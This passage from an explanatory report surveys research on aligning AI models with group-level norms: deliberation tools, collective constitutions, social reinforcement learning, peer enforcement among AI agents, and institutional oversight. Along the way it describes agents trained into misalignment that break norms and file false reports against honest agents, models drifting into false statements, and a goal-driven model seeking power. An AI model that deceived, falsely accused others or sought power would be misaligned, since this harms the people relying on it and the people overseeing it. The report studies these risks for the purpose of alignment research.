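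Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, uses a language model as a mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The model drafts several statements that the group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the one with the best combined predicted ranking. Members then criticize it, and the model revises it. In experiments with several thousand people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

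A developer could use the final statements as rules for training. But the experiments measured whether people liked a statement and whether they agreed more, not whether living by it would make them better off. A group in which nobody knows how employers react could enthusiastically agree on a harmful rule. The method's advantage is that the criticism round lets anyone who does know say so.

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals through an online tool called Polis. The researchers turned the widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

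These participants judged rules, so the project changed both who judged and what they judged. It involved less deliberation than the Habermas Machine, because people on Polis vote on statements without replying to them. The tests measured the model's answers but not their effects on any community. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is a way of combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

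### Learning from social life

Discussion can only reveal what someone in the group already knows. To find effects that nobody has noticed, a developer would have to train on what happens when people or models interact.

In an early version of this idea, a model learned a group's norm by watching its members. In *Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), copies of GPT-4 played the ultimatum game while secretly following the same policy, such as selfishness or altruism. An assistant read the record of their games and rewrote its own instructions to match. After a single revision, it usually made similar offers.

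The assistant's learning was limited. When it had learned to be selfish with dollars and Fränken and colleagues switched to grams of medicine, its initial altruism strongly influenced its offers. More importantly, an assistant that copies what a group does will copy selfishness as readily as fairness. They showed that a model could learn a norm without anyone stating it, but not that it could tell whether the norm did any good.

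The 2026 position paper *Rethinking AI Alignment* proposes a broader approach called Social Reinforcement Learning, which places models in social environments where other agents observe them, criticize them, remember how they behaved and punish them. The paper argues that standard training compresses complicated human values into fixed scores, which then stop matching what people wanted. It claims this "feedback collapse" leads models to make false statements and drift toward exploitative or harmful equilibria.

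Such a model could face the consequences of its actions, which standard RLHF leaves out. If it inflated recommendation letters, simulated employers might stop believing it. But punishment can also sustain useless rules, such as the one about throwing tokens into a river. Social Reinforcement Learning would favour useful norms only if the environment also disadvantaged harmful ones, for example by letting groups that keep them fall behind.

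The other agents may also be poor teachers. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that RLHF treats errors in feedback as random noise around the truth, but people's feedback can be consistently flattering, careless or deliberately misleading. In that case, collecting more feedback would not help. The paper describes the task as "judging the judges" as well as learning from them.

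### Enforcement among AI agents

The most detailed test of social enforcement among models shows why it matters to judge the enforcers as well. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings in which agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent could report another for breaking them. At first, a single report removed the accused agent.

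Half of the agents in each population were bad. In one version, the researchers had made them bad by training them on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the three settings. These agents broke the norms more often than the good agents. In advertising and in the chatbot market, they also filed many false reports, which nobody had trained them to do, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

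The same kind of agent mostly told the truth in the fishing game. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that self-interest explains the difference. An advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, but a fisher gains most when those who overfish are removed. Peer enforcement may work better where the enforcers depend on the public good.

The researchers then tried better ways of handling reports. In the most reliable one, each agent has a reputation

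$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that a small language model has confirmed, $f$ is the number it has rejected, and $k$ sets the penalty for false reports. Reports from agents with a low reputation count for less. An agent starts at 0.67, and with $k=3$ it falls to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. The penalty grows so that agents can't make up for false reports with true ones. After ten of each, an agent's reputation is 0.07, but it would be 0.52 if every report counted equally.

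The table gives results for the populations whose bad agents came from the unrelated training. The score measures how well a system removes agents that break norms while sparing the others. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| How the system handles reports | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone who is reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
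| Checks, and removes agents that report falsely | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation, all reports count equally | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation, growing penalty for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false accusers backfired in the chatbot market, because good agents also make mistakes. The growing penalty ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

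Ye and Steinhardt tested how to enforce norms they had chosen in advance. The checking model compared behavior with a written rule, so it would have enforced a useless rule just as well. The system removed agents instead of retraining them. A developer could train a model on which of its actions led to punishment, but the quality of that training would depend on the norms and the reports.

### When copies do better by differing

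Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, change the signal in another way. They ask which behaviour spreads when people keep and copy the versions of a model that succeed and discard those that fail. In their model, each copy chooses between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment, which is the same for all copies, rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. Copies that chose the rewarded option leave $m$ copies of themselves, and the rest leave none.

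A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time. If 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct, a copy's average chance of success is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. But a population that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. The table covers four generations in which the environment rewards the task and one in which it rewards good conduct. Each success produces two new copies.

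| Copies that choose the task | One copy's chance of success | Population after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Extinct |
| 90% | 74% | 2.1 times the original |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 times the original |
| 50% | 50% | Same as the original |

In general, if the environment rewards the task with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of copies choose it, the long-run growth rate is

$$\log m+p\log f+(1-p)\log(1-f)$$

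This is highest when $f=p$. Investors face the same mathematics when they divide their money among bets to avoid losing everything at once.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Every copy must face the same conditions, those conditions must not depend on what the copies do, failure must be total, and there must be so many copies that the shares are exact. If each copy had a different user who judged it separately, always choosing the task would be best. If conditions were shared only half the time, the best share would be 88%. If copies that broke the rule of conduct still left 20% as many copies as successful ones, every copy should choose the task.

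The population here consists of copies of the model, not the people who use it. As Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, what benefits the copies benefits people only if people reward the right things. Suppose the referees who use the model reward it for each letter and always prefer the inflated one. Then $p=1$ for inflation, and the fastest-growing population inflates every letter. Selection among many copies can't add information about trust that the rewards don't contain.

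The paper is more useful on how later training can erase what a model has learned. Its small neural networks first learned from simulated human judgments and then entered a test environment that rewarded only finishing the task. After 21 such lessons per situation, networks that kept practising on their whole history broke about 12% of the time the rules that people had always upheld. Similar networks that learned only from the latest example broke those rules more than 97% of the time after three or four lessons. If language models behave the same way, a developer who taught a model a group-level norm would need to keep training the model on it during later training on computer-checked tasks.

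Differences between copies can also benefit people directly, as in the traffic example. If the model recommended the side street to a random 17% of the 1,000 drivers, about 170 would take it, and the number would exceed 200 on fewer than one morning in 100. The drivers as a group do best when the model gives different answers to the same question, but a rater who saw two of these answers side by side would prefer the one with the quicker route.

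### Leaving some norms to institutions

A model doesn't have to contain every norm itself. Gillian Hadfield has long argued that societies depend on "normative infrastructure", the institutions and practices through which people settle what is acceptable and enforce it. In 2012, Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed that the central feature of law is a public institution that classifies conduct as right or wrong, so that ordinary people know which behaviour others will join them in punishing. Applied to AI, this suggests building models that can look up and follow such rulings, and institutions that can hold the models to them.

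A professional body could audit a sample of reference letters and penalize those that praise applicants more highly than the referee's honest opinion supports. An inflated letter gains the applicant 9.98 points, so if auditors catch one in ten, the penalty has to be about 100 points to remove the incentive. Because the penalty applies whichever model wrote the letter, a developer that refuses to inflate letters would no longer lose customers to one that agrees.

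Institutions can also change a rule without retraining a model, and different places can keep different rules, which matters if punishment helps cooperation in Boston but not in Muscat. The fishermen in Alanya might have found it harder to improve their rules by trial and error if a developer had written the first version into a widely used model.

The main weakness of relying on institutions is that they can act on a problem only after someone notices it. Courts and regulators are slow, powerful companies may influence them, and no institution will write rules about details like bright feathers on arrows. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments speed up regulation by licensing private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business while meeting targets set by the government. Competition might make these regulators quicker, but also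 more lenient toward the companies that pay them.

### The good citizen and the user

Davidson and MacAskill want models to do more than follow rules and refuse harmful requests. They compare a good model to a city planner who points out a flood risk in a new housing development without being asked. They argue that models should sometimes act this way to benefit people other than the user, even when it makes them slightly less helpful. Each such act may achieve little, but the same tendency in systems that advise companies and governments everywhere could have enormous effects.

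Developers could use this to overrule their users. A company might train a model to promote its own politics, or to turn people against regulating it, and call this good citizenship. Davidson and MacAskill answer that companies should choose only uncontroversial aims and publish them. They suggest asking what users would want from models in all situations, including when other people are using them. This is again a comparison of rules. It gives developers a reason for overriding a user's request, and the user might accept that reason in advance.

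In the traffic example, all 1,000 drivers might agree that the model should send only some of them down the side street, but on any given morning about 830 of them would get a slower route than the one they asked for. Those drivers can't tell whether the model is choosing at random or favouring customers who pay more. Publishing the rule would help only if outsiders could also check that the model follows it.

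Restricting models to uncontroversial aims also excludes many of the difficult cases. In the version of the letter example where inflation helps 100 weak candidates and harms the other 900, the weak candidates have good reason to object to an honesty rule. A developer could still have its model refuse to write inflated letters, but would have to defend the refusal as a choice between competing interests. In either case, the model should tell the referee what it won't do, because secretly toning down the praise to protect employers' trust in letters would betray the referee's trust in the model.

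Davidson and MacAskill also note that a model with ambitious social goals might seek power to achieve them, so they prefer modest habits, such as pointing out large risks, and would rank these below rules against deception and sabotage. People and separate AI systems would work out which habits do the most good, and developers would train those habits into the models that people use. This approach suits norms with group-level functions, because a model can follow such a norm without calculating its effects in every conversation.

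### Choosing the group, the period and the measure

All of these proposals need someone to decide whose welfare counts, over what period, and how to measure it. The people who decide are those who write a constitution, choose the members of a deliberating group, design a simulated society or set the limits of a regulator's authority. Earlier cases in this report show how much these decisions can matter.

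| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Group | One Maine harbour gang: cut intruders' lines | The whole coast: leave them alone |
| Period | 10 rounds of a public-goods game: ban punishment | 50 rounds: allow it |
| Measure | Total benefit to applicants: keep letters honest | Benefit to the weakest candidates: inflate them |

More data would not settle these disagreements. A researcher who knew exactly how line-cutting affects every boat in Maine would still have to decide whether to count the boats outside the gang. Using individual ratings also means deciding whom to count, over what period, and by what measure. Developers who use them choose by default to count the person being served, over the few minutes it takes to judge an answer, by how much the rater likes it. Anyone who objects to choosing a group should object to that choice too.

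However, measuring results across a whole population gives more power to whoever chooses the measure. A rater who dislikes an answer can mark it down, but people whose losses aren't measured have no comparable way to object. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the measure, reporting results separately for each affected group, and letting people outside the company challenge the measure.

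Repeating the process raises another difficulty, because people's choices about what to share and keep affect the next model's training data. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study repeated selection based on the Bradley–Terry formula, where one party chooses what the model learns and the public chooses which outputs are kept and shared. They prove that no such process can at once preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and produce a result that doesn't depend on the starting point. A developer who trains each new model on data from a society that the previous model helped to shape would have to give up at least one of the three.
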